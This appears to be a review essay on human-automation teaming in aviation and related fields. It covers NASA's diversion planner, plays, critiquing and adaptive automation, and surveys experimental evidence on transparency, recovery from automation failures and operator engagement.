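NASA's Emergency Landing Planner, which it developed between 2007 and 2012, shows why an operator may need reasons as well as a recommendation. According to Lachter and colleagues, the program considers every runway within 150 miles, searches for routes around weather and terrain, and ranks the results in under ten seconds. It gives each leg of a route a probability of success:

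*P*<sub>leg</sub> = (*P*<sub>stable</sub> × *P*<sub>weather</sub><sup>*S*</sup>)<sup>*D*</sup>

*P*<sub>stable</sub> is the chance of getting safely through one nautical mile of stable flight, and *P*<sub>weather</sub> is the same chance for a mile of light weather. *D* is apparently the distance in miles and *S* the severity of the weather. The program then multiplies the result by further factors for the approach and the runway.

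With invented values of 0.9999 and 0.9995, a 100-mile leg gets 0.99 in clear air (*S* = 0) and 0.85 in weather of severity 3. The clear-air leg also gets about 0.85 if it ends at a short runway with a factor of 0.86 for its length. A pilot with a light aircraft might accept the short runway and refuse the storm, but can't tell from the final number alone which risk is involved. The planner therefore listed the main risks beside each airport.

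A later NASA tool, used at a ground station, chose airports for several aircraft. Its original version gave a ranked list, and the team version added the reasoning behind the ranking and the weight of each factor. Pilots had found the tool's numbers misleading, so the designers replaced them with plain-English categories.

The Pilot's Associate, a US military programme that began in 1986, assessed the situation for fighter pilots and recommended responses, but could not explain its recommendations or answer questions about them. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, warn that this could encourage complacency, since pilots had no way to check the reasoning. Explanations would let pilots check it, but would not ensure that they did.

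#### Negotiation

In a negotiated decision, either the person or the machine can detect a problem, analyse it, suggest options and compare them. In NASA's design, they exchange constraints, weights, reasons and confidence levels at each stage. Operators at the ground station could change the weights with sliders and see how the recommended airports changed.

Sliders let the operator correct the weights of factors the designers included, but not add a factor they left out. If local police have just closed the road from an airport to the hospital, the operator has to be able to rule that airport out or propose another plan. The NASA presentation lists "limited ability to suggest alternatives" among the unfinished work, so the prototype may have handled new priorities better than new proposals.

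#### Plays

*Playbook*, a system that Miller and colleagues developed mainly for uncrewed aircraft and mobile robots, is named after the manoeuvres that a sports coach works out in advance and a team carries out when somebody calls them. An operator directs the automation in the same way, by calling plays. For a diversion, one play might have the computer list airports and leave everything else to the operator, while another might have it recommend an airport and fly there. By choosing a play, the operator can set the level of automation for many subtasks at once. The system can also warn that a play will not work, for example because there is too little fuel.

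Operators state their intention by calling a play, so the machine does not have to infer it. In the US Air Force's IMPACT system, one person uses plays to direct several uncrewed vehicles. The operator can change any part of a play while it is running, and software then reassigns the vehicles to match the change.

Somebody has to write plays beforehand, so they help less in situations nobody foresaw. Mosier and her co-authors add that Playbook cannot recognise from the context which play is needed. NASA's designers concluded that their own plays needed branching logic, so that a plan could change if conditions did. They also concluded that participants did not always understand what a play was for.

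#### Critiquing

In critiquing, the operator makes a plan and the machine then comments on it. Suppose a dispatcher chooses an airport and the computer warns that its runway is too short when wet. The dispatcher has already thought about the route, fuel and weather, so critiquing should produce the active processing that Endsley and Kiris found missing when an expert system did the navigation. The dispatcher also still has a plan if the computer offers no useful criticism.

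A critic, which checks the operator's plan, has the same gaps in its rules as a machine that proposes plans. It may miss a problem, and the operator may assume the plan is sound because it raises no objection. Even then, a person has thought the plan through, whereas an operator who is given a bad proposal may accept it without considering another. The drawback of a critic is that the operator still does most of the planning.

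The French *Copilote Electronique*, planned for military aircraft, was meant partly to critique pilots' decisions. Its designers wanted a dialogue that would lead pilots to question their own assessment of the situation. After a pilot chose an action, the system would evaluate its consequences before the action took effect. But the designers also planned for the system to filter information and offer a short list of actions, so much of the thinking would already be done when the pilot chose. Mosier and colleagues found little published about the system and did not know whether anyone had built it.

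#### Adaptive and adaptable automation

Adaptive automation might take over a pilot's fuel management when sensors suggest that the pilot is overloaded, then hand it back later. This saves the pilot from reassigning tasks at the busiest moment. But the more a system adapts to its operator, the harder its behaviour may be to predict, and Klein and his co-authors warn that operators may then be reluctant to adapt how they work. Adaptive automation can also leave pilots out of the loop if they do not know whether the computer has taken over the fuel.

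Adaptable automation avoids that surprise by letting the operator make the change, but the operator then has to notice that a change is needed and find time to make it. The Pilot's Associate let pilots decide how much help they wanted, but handing over tasks added to their workload in fast-changing situations.

The Army's helicopter version was a compromise. The software inferred what the crew was trying to do and displayed its conclusions on four lighted buttons, which showed the mission context and the top-priority tasks of the pilot, the copilot and the system. Crew members could press a button to correct a wrong inference. The help was still adaptive, but the crew could see the basis for it and change it.

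### NASA's remedies

Lachter and colleagues matched each of their four problems with automation to remedies from these designs.

| Problem | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|
| Automation is brittle | Negotiated decisions add human flexibility to what the system does |
| It is opaque | The machine presents its reasons and confidence in terms the operator can easily understand |
| People's trust is miscalibrated | The displayed reasons help the operator know when to trust it |
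| Operators fall out of the loop | The operator directs the interface, the automation is adaptable, and the two interact more |

Eight tenets underlie these remedies. The machine should be transparent, give its reasons and show how confident it is. The operator and machine should share a language, goals and plans, and agree who is responsible for what. The machine should also guess as little as possible about what the operator wants. Plays serve this last aim, which is also a reason to prefer adaptable automation to adaptive automation.

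The remedy for brittleness would make the combined system more flexible but leave the machine as brittle as before. For it to work, somebody has to notice that the recommendation does not fit the situation, and the operator has to know something that the machine lacks, have a way to enter it, and have time to do so. If each of these four conditions held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 41% of the time.

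The crew of flight 214 noticed the problem too late, and Waymo's agents could not keep up with requests during the San Francisco power cut. A negotiated design would help in cases like these only if it enabled people to notice problems in time and keep up with requests.

NASA expects frequent negotiation to solve the crew's problem by keeping operators in the loop and ready to notice problems. That could work at a station where an operator reroutes aircraft for weather several times a shift. It would help less where the machine needs a negotiated decision once a year, because the operator would still spend most of their working time monitoring.

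Brittleness also makes teamwork harder. *Machine and Network Elements of Team Decision Making*, a chapter in a US National Academies report, points out that people's performance usually declines gradually, while a brittle machine's does not. Teammates who see one of them struggling can step in, but a sudden failure gives them no chance to. The chapter suggests that machines with more information about their own state could help. Negotiation therefore works best with a machine that can already detect some of its limits, and the most brittle machines may benefit least from it.

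### Urgent decisions and neural networks

Lachter and his co-authors caution that two-way communication may not suit urgent situations or automation that lacks structure, such as neural networks. These restrictions are serious because brittleness does the most harm in emergencies and much modern AI consists of neural networks.

The low-speed alert on flight 214, for example, came too late for any discussion of options. NASA's partial solution is to use plays to move the negotiation to a quieter time. A crew might agree before the descent that if the speed falls more than 5 knots below target, the automation will add thrust and announce it. The automation can then act at once in an emergency without surprising the crew. This works only for emergencies that somebody has thought of beforehand.

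Neural networks make negotiation difficult because the operator needs something to adjust. A conventional planner has a weight for medical facilities, which the operator can see and increase. A network trained on thousands of past diversions might recommend good airports without any single number that represents medical facilities. An operator who disagreed could reject the recommendation but might not be able to correct it.

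Lyons and colleagues describe the same difficulty in systems that learn by trial and error, which they think may be both the most capable partners and the hardest to understand. In a cooperative computer game, one such program learned to spin its spaceship constantly as it flew, for no obvious reason, but a human player could still work with it. A program playing Pac-Man moved towards a dangerous ghost when there were pellets to eat nearby. Similar behaviour would be much more disturbing in a wingman. Lyons and colleagues conclude that people may have to adapt to such machines, as well as the machines to people.

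Language models, neural networks that can hold a conversation, have changed part of this since NASA's caution in 2017. Earlier assistants could say very little about a plan. MITRE's Digital Copilot for pilots flying alone answered a limited set of factual questions, such as whether an airport's tower would be open on arrival. Johnson and Vera cite a criticism that Siri avoided real dialogue by matching one input to one output. A current language model can discuss alternatives at length. It can also take in a remark such as "the road to that hospital is closed" even if no designer provided a button for it, which removes one of the main weaknesses of sliders.

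Talking with a language model does not let an operator inspect the network's structure, though. The model's explanation of a recommendation is more text from the same network, and it may be convincing without describing what produced the recommendation. The operator can test the explanation to some extent by asking what the model would recommend if the facts were different. If the stated reason for choosing an airport is its hospital, the operator can ask about a case where the hospital is closed. An unchanged answer would cast doubt on the explanation, unless the airport was also the best choice for other reasons. Such tests take time, so they are more useful when planning a flight than during an emergency.

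Another option is to use the language model only as an interpreter, which would turn the operator's remark into a constraint, show it on the screen, and pass it to a conventional planner. The operator could then check the constraint and see how the planner used it. This keeps NASA's kind of negotiation and makes it easier to express new information, but it gives up any advantage a neural network might have in making the plan itself. The interpreter can also misinterpret a remark. "Get us down quickly" might mean the nearest runway to one pilot and the nearest suitable hospital to another.

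### Is "teammate" the wrong idea?

These designs might be just as useful without calling the machine a teammate. A tool could also offer explanations, adjustable priorities, named plans and warnings. Shneiderman's argument that good design can combine high automation with high human control supports this view. If this view is right, the word "teammate" adds only expectations about the machine, which may be false.

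Human teammates can commit to a goal, care whether the team succeeds, and answer for what they do. Even *Ten Challenges* accepts that no machine that existed or was foreseeable in 2004 could fully enter the kind of compact that people make. It suggests that machines might one day join a team in the way a young child or a novice can, interpreting language literally, anticipating poorly and missing nuance. It also cites Billings and Woods, who argued that people and machines will always differ in their ability to coordinate, and that this difference will always make human-machine teams hard to design.

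The false expectations could do harm. People often work out what a colleague is thinking by imagining themselves in the colleague's place, but *Ten Challenges* says this usually fails with machines. A human copilot who stopped controlling the thrust would still know that low speed was dangerous, whereas an autothrottle in hold mode would not. A pilot who thinks of the autothrottle as a colleague may be more likely to forget this. The label might also make it less clear who is in charge, even though the pilot remains legally responsible.

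Lyons and colleagues reply that people respond to machines socially whether designers intend it or not, so designers may as well use the tendency. They think this matters most when a machine has a lot of autonomy and the person depends on it heavily, as with the robotic wingman. A pilot who had to second-guess everything it did would get little benefit from it. In their account, a team has five elements: the machine has enough authority to act, it communicates, it makes its intentions clear, it shares an understanding of the task and the team with the person, and the two are interdependent. They do not apply this account to every machine. An automated warehouse cart, for example, can choose its own route and avoid people without any social relationship.

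This is a good reason to study how people see machines, but a weaker reason to encourage them to see one as a friend. The review reports that when asked about technology they considered intelligent, about a third of workers called it a teammate. That is evidence of how people talk, not of whether they work better. A pilot's belief that a wingman "has his back" is useful only if the aircraft will help, and evidence of its reliability in similar situations would be a better basis for relying on it. The review also notes an argument that the benevolence people attribute to automation belongs to its designer. It draws mostly on military research and warns against applying its lessons too freely elsewhere.

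Johnson and Vera defend the idea of human-machine teams without relying on humanlike qualities. They compare playing a piece of music alone with playing it as a duet. The notes are the same, but in a duet each player must also keep track of the other and adjust. To them, teamwork is the knowledge, skill and strategy needed to manage this interdependence. They consider dogs much better teammates than the most sophisticated machines in use at the time, even though dogs lack the language skills of a digital assistant.

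This answers the objection that a machine cannot be a teammate because it lacks a human mind, since a guide dog lacks one too. It also brings the two sides much closer, because if a teammate is anything designed to be observable, predictable and directable, a very good tool may qualify. Researchers already disagree about which systems count as teammates. Mosier and her co-authors classify Playbook as supervisory control, while Lyons's review presents IMPACT, which also relies on plays, as an example of human-autonomy teaming.

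### Where the designs would differ

People who want automation to be a tool and people who want it to be a teammate could both support a diversion planner that explained its choices and accepted corrections. They are more likely to disagree about the decisions in the table below, which simplifies a range of views.

| Design choice | Machine as a tool | Team based on interdependence | Machine as a social teammate |
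|---|---|---|---|
| When it acts without a new instruction | Only in ways the operator has specified | When this helps the joint work and the operator can redirect it | When it judges that the team needs it, within its authority |
| What it infers about the operator | As little as possible | What it needs for coordination | The operator's goals, workload and need for help |
| How it communicates | Status, results and warnings | Also reasons and upcoming actions | Also support and good intentions |

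NASA's designers want to make the automation a teammate, but they also want the operator to direct it and the machine to guess as little as possible, which people who prefer automation to be a tool would also like. Designers can therefore combine features from both approaches, and researchers can test each feature separately. To test social language, for instance, they could give two groups the same warning about an unsuitable runway, worded as "Runway too short when wet" for one group and "I'm worried about this runway, and I want to help you find a better one" for the other. Since the information is the same, any difference in how well the groups responded would come from the wording.

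Disagreements about how much initiative a machine should take matter more in practice. In one simulation, the Pilot's Associate detected a stuck fuel valve, switched it, and then told the pilot. The pilot had authorised this before the mission, so even someone who wanted the machine to remain a tool could accept it. People would disagree about a fault the pilot had not mentioned beforehand. A tool would report the fault and wait, while a machine with a teammate's authority might fix it first. That could save the aircraft if the pilot was too busy to respond, or it could leave him with an aircraft in a state he did not expect.

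## Do team designs cope better with failures and new situations?

A team design reduces brittleness only if the people using it recover more often when the machine is wrong or faces a new situation. Experiments often measure easier things, such as whether operators like the design or how they handle problems the machine can already solve. NASA's trial compared its diversion planner with and without team features. It produced plenty of evidence about which version participants preferred, but very little about whether the team features helped them recover when the planner was wrong or faced a new situation.

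### NASA's flight-following trial

In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task* (Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, 2017), four dispatchers and two airline pilots looked after up to 30 simulated airliners from a ground station. After about three and a half hours of training, each participant completed two 50-minute scenarios, one with the team features and one without, and the order varied between participants. Each scenario needed about six diversions, for reasons such as bad weather at the destination, an open cargo door or a critically ill passenger.

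In both versions, the operator called a play and the planner ranked the airports. The team version added the display of factors, the weight sliders, and an on-screen checklist that divided the tasks between operator and automation. In the other version, the checklist was on paper.

All six participants preferred the team version. They also rated several statements about the planner after each scenario.

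| Rating, from 1 to 9 | With team features | Without | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the diversions they chose were appropriate | 7.83 | 6.33 | .01 |
| Confidence that the planner's recommendations were appropriate | 6.67 | 5.33 | .17 |
| Recommendations were acceptable | 6.67 | 5.33 | .12 |
| Would rely on the planner without hesitation | 5.67 | 5.17 | .41 |
| Would rely on it for a very hard, urgent task | 8.00 | 7.33 | .24 |

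Only the difference in the first row is statistically significant. With five independent comparisons, at least one would reach *p* = .01 by chance about 5% of the time, so that result is less certain than it looks. It also concerns operators' confidence, which can increase without their choosing better airports.

Strybel, Keeler and colleagues found in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming* that the same six people took an average of 101 seconds to make each flight plan change with the team features, compared with 64 seconds without them (*p* = .026). With these features, they looked at the planner for about twice as long and somewhat less at other displays, such as the flight instruments and charts. They rated their workload lower during the team scenario, but the researchers give no significance test for that difference.

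The extra 37 seconds would hardly matter with a faulty windscreen heater, but they could with a fire on board, since an aircraft flying at 480 knots would cover about five nautical miles in that time. Strybel and his co-authors ask at the end of their results whether the extra time led to better resolutions, but they do not answer. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming in a Flight Following Task*, a summary for a NATO working group, Shively (2017) concludes that the data suggest potential disadvantages of teaming as well as advantages.

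The two accounts of the experiment also differ on what the plainer version displayed. Brandt and colleagues say both versions had a window with reasons for the recommended airport, while Strybel and colleagues list the reasons only for the team version. If Brandt's description is right, the experiment compared a fairly transparent planner with a more transparent one, which could help explain the small differences in the ratings.

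Neither account describes a trial that took the planner beyond what it was designed to handle. The failures were in the aircraft, not the planner. The planner's designers had written 13 plays, each with preset weights, for scripted events of the kind a diversion planner is meant to handle. Participants agreed that adjustable weights improved the planner's ability to handle unusual situations, with an average rating of 7.83, but the experiment did not test that ability.

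The lavatory fire came closest to testing this. Five of the six participants changed the weight on distance during the fire, while at most two changed any weight in each of the other events. The preset weights apparently did not match what most operators wanted in a fire, and the sliders let them adjust the weights. This is modest evidence that operators will use a team feature to correct a wrong priority.

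### A problem with no slider

Brandt's team illustrates the planner with a medical emergency. The planner ranked Cheyenne first because its airport was 3 nautical miles from a trauma centre. Denver was closer to the aircraft, but its trauma centre was further from the airport.

With invented scores and only two factors, raising the weight on arrival time puts Denver first instead.

| Airport | Medical care | Arrival time | Total if medical care weighs 0.7 and time 0.3 | Total if medical care weighs 0.3 and time 0.7 |
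|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheyenne | 0.9 | 0.5 | **0.78** | 0.62 |
| Denver | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.59 | **0.71** |

Suppose the trauma centre in Cheyenne has closed for the night. The planner has no factor for closures, so it still gives Cheyenne 0.9 for medical care. If it used 0 instead, Cheyenne's total under the first set of weights would fall to 0.15, far below Denver's.

The operator can make the planner rank Denver first by setting the weight on time above about 0.57, but this means falsely entering that medical care matters less for this patient. The new weight also affects how other airports rank. Suppose a small airfield nearby scores 0.2 for medical care and 1.0 for time. Denver then comes first only while the weight on time is between about 0.57 and 0.60. Above that, the planner recommends the airfield, where the patient would get almost no care.

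The operator therefore has to know about the closure and overrule the planner. NASA's operators could look up other airports and choose one, with or without the team features. The team version might help, because a display that says "trauma centre, 3 miles" shows what the recommendation depends on, and a careful dispatcher might then phone the hospital. It might also do harm if the detail made the recommendation seem too sound to need checking. To find out which happens more often, researchers would have to close the hospital without warning and count how many operators in each condition still sent the patient to Cheyenne.

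### A poor first suggestion

In an experiment reported in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) had professionals use a planner that had reached its limits. They randomly assigned 30 airline pilots to three versions of a planning tool, ten to each, and gave them four cases in which they had to decide whether and how to reroute a flight.

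In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route on a map, and the computer worked out the fuel, the arrival time and the best altitudes. In the second version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route that met them. The third version had all these functions and also suggested a route automatically as soon as it detected a problem. The researchers called all three "cooperative". In the second and third, pilots could change the constraints, ask again, or draw a route of their own, which is the sort of exchange NASA later built into its planner.

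In the first two cases, the computer's suggestions were sound.

| Pilots out of 10 who | Sketching only | Suggestion on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flew the computer's route in the first case | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Worked out detours on both sides of the storm in the first case | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Took the faster northern detour in the second case | 6 | 9 | 10 |

In the first case, all 30 pilots went north of the storm, but six of those who sketched stayed further from it than the computer's route did. Layton and his co-authors thought this was because pilots who drew a route one leg at a time had to zoom in on the place where the flight could turn south. There they saw how close that leg came to the storm and started to wonder whether the forecast was right. Most pilots who received a finished route looked at it on the national map, where it seemed to clear the storm easily.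 The researchers preferred this explanation to the label "overreliance", which they thought gave little insight into how the design affected the pilots' thinking.

The researchers had made the same mistake. Before the experiment, they predicted that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they did not notice that this applied to the first case until they saw the results.

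The second case favoured the computer. Four of the ten sketchers went south, into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the sketchers had not looked at the wind map, an ordinary oversight that a suggestion from the computer would have prevented.

The third case was a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio through scattered thunderstorms taken from real weather data. The computer treated the forecast as certain. Its automatic suggestion passed between two severe storms that could have grown together, and very close to the forecast position of another intense storm. A pilot who knew how volatile summer storms in Texas are would have had good reason to reject it. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, 1997) reports results for the three designs from 27 dispatchers and 30 pilots. A suggestion that came early in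 people's own evaluation of the problem affected how they assessed the situation and compared alternatives, and a poor suggestion could strongly influence them toward a poor decision.

These people had the final say, the relevant expertise and several ways to question the machine. Layton's pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying, and their experience had no apparent relationship to their performance. Keeping a competent person in charge is therefore a weaker defence against brittleness than it sounds, at least when that person starts from the machine's answer.

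More transparency might not have helped much either. The researchers had told the pilots that the suggested route was based on avoiding all turbulence and rain. This was true, and the route did avoid both in the forecast. But the explanation left out a flawed assumption, that the weather would develop exactly as forecast. A list of the factors a planner used won't show an operator what its designers left out, unless the operator notices the gap.

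The evidence about bad advice comes from a single scenario, so it can't show how often such advice misleads people. The pilots also all saw the four cases in the same order, and those who received suggestions got two good ones before the poor one. That may have made them more trusting, although people would usually come to trust a brittle system in service in the same way.

### Criticism instead of proposals

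If a machine's early proposal steers people's thinking, it may be safer for the machine to critique plans they make themselves. Guerlain, Smith and colleagues tried this with medical technologists who identify antibodies in patients' blood. The technologists work partly by elimination, mixing a patient's sample with red cells that carry known antigens and seeing which cells react. If a cell carrying a given antigen doesn't react, they can often rule out the matching antibody. Ruling out an antibody the patient has could lead to a harmful transfusion.

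*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 2020) compared two roles for the computer in a pilot study of 32 certified technologists. In the first, the computer completed parts of the analysis when the technologist asked. In the second, the technologist did the analysis while the computer checked for errors and commented on them. Technologists who used the first version made 29% more errors.

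That increase is relative to the critiquing version, so if critiquing left 10 errors in a set of cases, automation would leave about 13. The figure also combines errors in cases the computer's rules covered with errors in cases they didn't, although the uncovered cases matter most for brittleness.

Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) reported a separate comparison in *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*. Technologists with a critiquing system misdiagnosed significantly fewer of four test cases than technologists with no computer support. This rules out the explanation that the other result arose only because a critic does less damage than automation.

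Critiquing might also fix the weakness of the sketching version in the flight-planning experiment. The pilots who drew their own routes thought harder about the storm, but some overlooked the wind. A critiquing program could have let them finish a southern route and then pointed out that a northern one would save eight minutes. They would have kept their doubts about the forecast while gaining the computer's wind data. None of the three flight planners worked this way, so this is a reasonable guess based on two experiments with different tasks.

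A pilot rerouting around a storm an hour ahead has time to make a plan before getting help, but a pilot with smoke in the cabin may need an airport at once. A designer could have the system normally critique people's plans and immediately propose its own only in emergencies. The system would then steer people most strongly when they have the least time to notice an error.

### Explanations and bad advice

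Critics of transparency can cite the Texas route, where knowing the computer's reason would not have exposed its mistake. The evidence for transparency is better when the mistake is visible. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments from safety-critical fields that varied how much the automation revealed about its workings. In six, people had to respond to the machine's proposals. Several of these found that with more transparency, people accepted more of the correct proposals and rejected more of the incorrect ones. No study in the review found that decisions became less accurate.

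Both halves of that result are necessary, because an operator can catch every error by rejecting everything. If a planner makes 100 proposals and 20 are wrong, that operator catches all 20 errors but throws away 80 good plans. Improvement on both counts means that people got better at telling good advice from bad, which they need to do when working with a brittle machine.

The tasks were often easier than recovering from a real surprise. In some studies, participants checked plans against criteria or constraints they had already received, so they could find the error by checking carefully. Noticing that a proposed drone is too slow for a mission is more like noticing that a runway is too short than knowing that a hospital has closed. Twelve of the 17 studies also used people without expertise in the field, typically students or local residents.

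One of the six studies tested NASA's diversion planner with airline pilots, who verified its plans less when it was more transparent. They may have found the information they needed on the display and had no reason to look elsewhere. That saves time while the display is right, but if the planner's data are out of date, a pilot would discover this by checking other sources.

Transparency can also draw operators' attention away from the process. The review covers three experiments in which licensed operators ran a simulated nuclear plant. In the first two, displays showed the automation's actions alongside the equipment it controlled, and the second also tried spoken feedback. Operators responded faster to upsets, detected more deviations and reported less workload. Their awareness improved only when the feedback explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed.

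In the third experiment, an automated agent started up the whole plant and reported its activities on separate displays. Operators detected fewer process deviations and made fewer checks with these displays than without them. van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that watching both the agent and the plant may have been too much for the operators, and that the separate displays drew their attention. Across the review, transparency was more useful to people who had to respond to proposals or intervene than to people who only watched, for whom the results were unclear.

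*Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* comes closer to testing doubt about the situation itself, which is harder to study than a wrong proposal. Participants diagnosed spacecraft faults with help from an AI, and some scenarios left the diagnosis highly uncertain. The paper reports that performance fell significantly in those scenarios, and that the most detailed explanations were particularly effective there. Explanations therefore seem to help when operators most need it. An explanation can lay out the possibilities when a diagnosis is uncertain, but it will omit the right one if the AI has no concept of the fault.

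Researchers should also measure performance separately from preference, because people may like an explanation that does not improve their decisions. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task* (Boyer, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that compares types of explanation in a dynamic simulator, with separate measures of performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference.

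### Noticing that something has failed

People can't recover from a failure they haven't noticed, and a machine teammate can make a large difference to whether they notice it. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues had ten certified drone pilots each supervise four simulated drones mapping a wildfire. The pilots could call plays to bring a drone home, land it immediately or give its route to another drone.

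In half the trials the pilots also had an assistant. It displayed a risk score for the mission, sent a message when the score changed, and recommended a play once the risk became moderate. They could type "why" to get the reasons. In some trials one drone's battery began to drain unusually fast, and in others the visibility fell for all four drones.

| Event | Pilots who acted without the assistant | Pilots who acted with it |
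|---|---|---|
| Battery draining on one drone | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Falling visibility | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The researchers report no significant differences in objective performance, but the battery result is unlikely to be due to chance. Eight pilots acted with the assistant but not without it, and none did the reverse. If the assistant had no effect, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur less than 1% of the time.

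The benefit may have come more from the warning than from the teamwork. Pilots without the assistant had to watch the battery readings themselves, and an ordinary low-battery alarm might have helped them just as much. To measure what the teamwork adds, researchers would have to give both groups the same alarm and only one group the reasons and recommendations.

The assistant was also right every time, because the researchers had scripted its risk scores and matched its recommendations to the events. Nine of the ten pilots followed the recommended play in both assisted trials, and half the pilots previewed a play before running it. Following the recommendations worked well here, but it would have been dangerous if the assistant had misread the situation, and the flight-planning experiments suggest that some pilots would have followed them anyway. The trial shows that an assistant can help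 people respond when the equipment it monitors fails, but it did not test how they would respond if the assistant itself failed.

The pilots did not rate themselves as more aware during the trials when they had the assistant. Their ratings averaged 27.25 out of 46 with it and 27.40 without it, even though most of them had missed the battery fault when working alone. People who have missed something don't know to lower their rating. According to van de Merwe's review, this questionnaire may also measure people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. After blocks of trials with the assistant, however, the pilots agreed more strongly that the station gave them enough awareness to deal with unplanned events. Studies that rely on self-ratings could therefore miss a real benefit, or report one that exists only in the operators' opinion.

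### When the teammate fails

A person who shares work with a machine may depend on it for tasks they could otherwise have arranged to do alone, so its failure can disrupt more than its own part of the job. Centeio Jorge, Bouman and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness*, studied this with a simple computer game in which a person and a robot carried boxes out of a house. Each could carry a light box alone. One of them could carry a medium box alone, but thirty times more slowly than usual, and a heavy box needed both.

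The 54 participants played the game twice. For half of them, the robot began to fail in the second game. Those participants came to trust and like the robot less. They also became less trustworthy towards it, which the researchers define as being less able or willing to do their share, help the robot and keep to the principles of the joint work.

In a team that depends heavily on joint work, losing cooperation after a failure can do more harm than the failure itself. The house contained 12 light boxes, 8 medium and 5 heavy, each worth 10 points before bonuses. A player who stopped carrying boxes with the robot could get 120 of the 250 points from the light boxes, plus points for any medium boxes they could drag out in time. Withdrawing from an unreliable partner can still be sensible, because with limited time, a player who suspects that the robot will drop a heavy box may do better by fetching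 light ones.

Designers could limit this by ensuring that operators can finish essential tasks without the machine, and by having the machine show what has failed and what still works. A pilot who knows only that a planner made a bad recommendation may abandon it altogether, but could keep using its fuel and weather calculations if it showed that only its medical data were out of date. The box-carrying experiment did not test these measures. It is also better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it would be among professionals, because its participants were mostly young people playing a game.

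Replacing a human teammate with a machine is a different comparison, because it removes a person who might have improvised. *When robots reshape teams* describes search-and-rescue missions in which the navigator was either a person or a robot. Teams found an average of 4.72 victims with the human navigator and 4.21 with the robot, a difference that was not statistically significant. Mission commanders trusted the robot less than the human, but safety officers' trust in the two did not differ significantly.

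The result is compatible with no difference or an important one. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published test statistic, runs from about 0.25 more victims found with the robot to about 1.3 fewer. The total number of victims a team finds also reflects ordinary performance unless the mission includes something the robot can't handle.

### How to test recovery

Evidence about recovery is scarce, even though there is a body of research on human-machine teams. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming: A Review and Analysis of the Empirical Literature*, O'Neill, McNeese and colleagues (2022) found 76 empirical articles that met their definition of human-autonomy teaming. They concluded that some findings are clear and consistent, but that researchers know much less about how these teams succeed than about how human teams do. They called in particular for research on the mechanisms that link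 a team's inputs to its results.

A team design would probably reduce brittleness through several steps, and a trial could measure each one. In the closed-hospital case, researchers could record whether operators learned of the closure, connected it with the planner's recommendation, and overruled the planner in time. If the team version failed, these records would show which step went wrong. Operators who never heard about the closure would need a better source of information, while those who heard and still chose Cheyenne would need a design that gave the planner's answer less influence.

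Strybel and colleagues recommend that evaluations include abnormal situations, operators with different levels of skill, long-term use and enough participants to detect a change. The last requirement is demanding, partly because the surprise works only once, so each person can take part in only one condition. If half of all operators would overrule the planner without team features and three quarters would do so with them, a trial would need nearly 60 people in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. NASA's experiment had six people in total, which was reasonable for its stated purpose, to demonstrate the features and collect feedback.

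A larger trial should also include the critiquing design, because NASA compared two planners that both proposed an airport first. If Smith's results hold for diversions, letting the dispatcher pick an airport before the planner does may matter more than adding explanations and sliders.

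## Do team designs keep operators engaged, skilled and in control?

Even if a human-machine team recovers well from a surprise in one session, its operator may still lose skill over the years or be bored for most of the shift. Few studies follow operators long enough to find out.

*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 104 empirical studies of people working with AI, published between 2015 and 2025. The main topic was performance in 24 of them and trust in 15. In the review's list of topics, job satisfaction and task satisfaction each appear once, and skill retention does not appear. Some of the ten studies classed under "perception" may also have covered satisfaction, since that category includes it.

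### Handing tasks over and back

Ideally, adaptive automation estimates a pilot's workload from signs such as heart rate and pupil size, and moves tasks between pilot and machine when the estimate crosses an upper or lower limit. These signals are noisy and differ between people. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, a November 2025 report for the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues consider it infeasible for now to turn them into reliable decisions. They instead calculated workload from the tasks active at each moment, using scores for 192 task combinations, so that they could study the handoffs without relying on physiological signals.

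Twenty-four Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flying hours, did four tasks at once on a desktop simulation. They steered a drifting circle onto a target, kept two fuel tanks near a set level, answered radio calls, and pressed buttons when lights came on. The automation could take over any of these tasks, but the researchers set it to score only about 80% (85% for steering), similar to a novice's score or slightly better.

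Each aviator completed four ten-minute blocks, one for each combination of two design choices. With voluntary handoffs, a switch turned red to suggest giving a task to the machine or green to suggest taking one back, and the aviator decided. With forced handoffs, the software moved tasks without the aviator's approval. The "transparent" display added a panel that showed the estimated workload and the limits, and let the aviator partly adjust how the software decided. The "opaque" display showed only the switches.

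During each block, the researchers froze the simulation and asked questions about it.

| Average score, from 0 to 1 | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the current state | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Understanding it | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Anticipating what comes next | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

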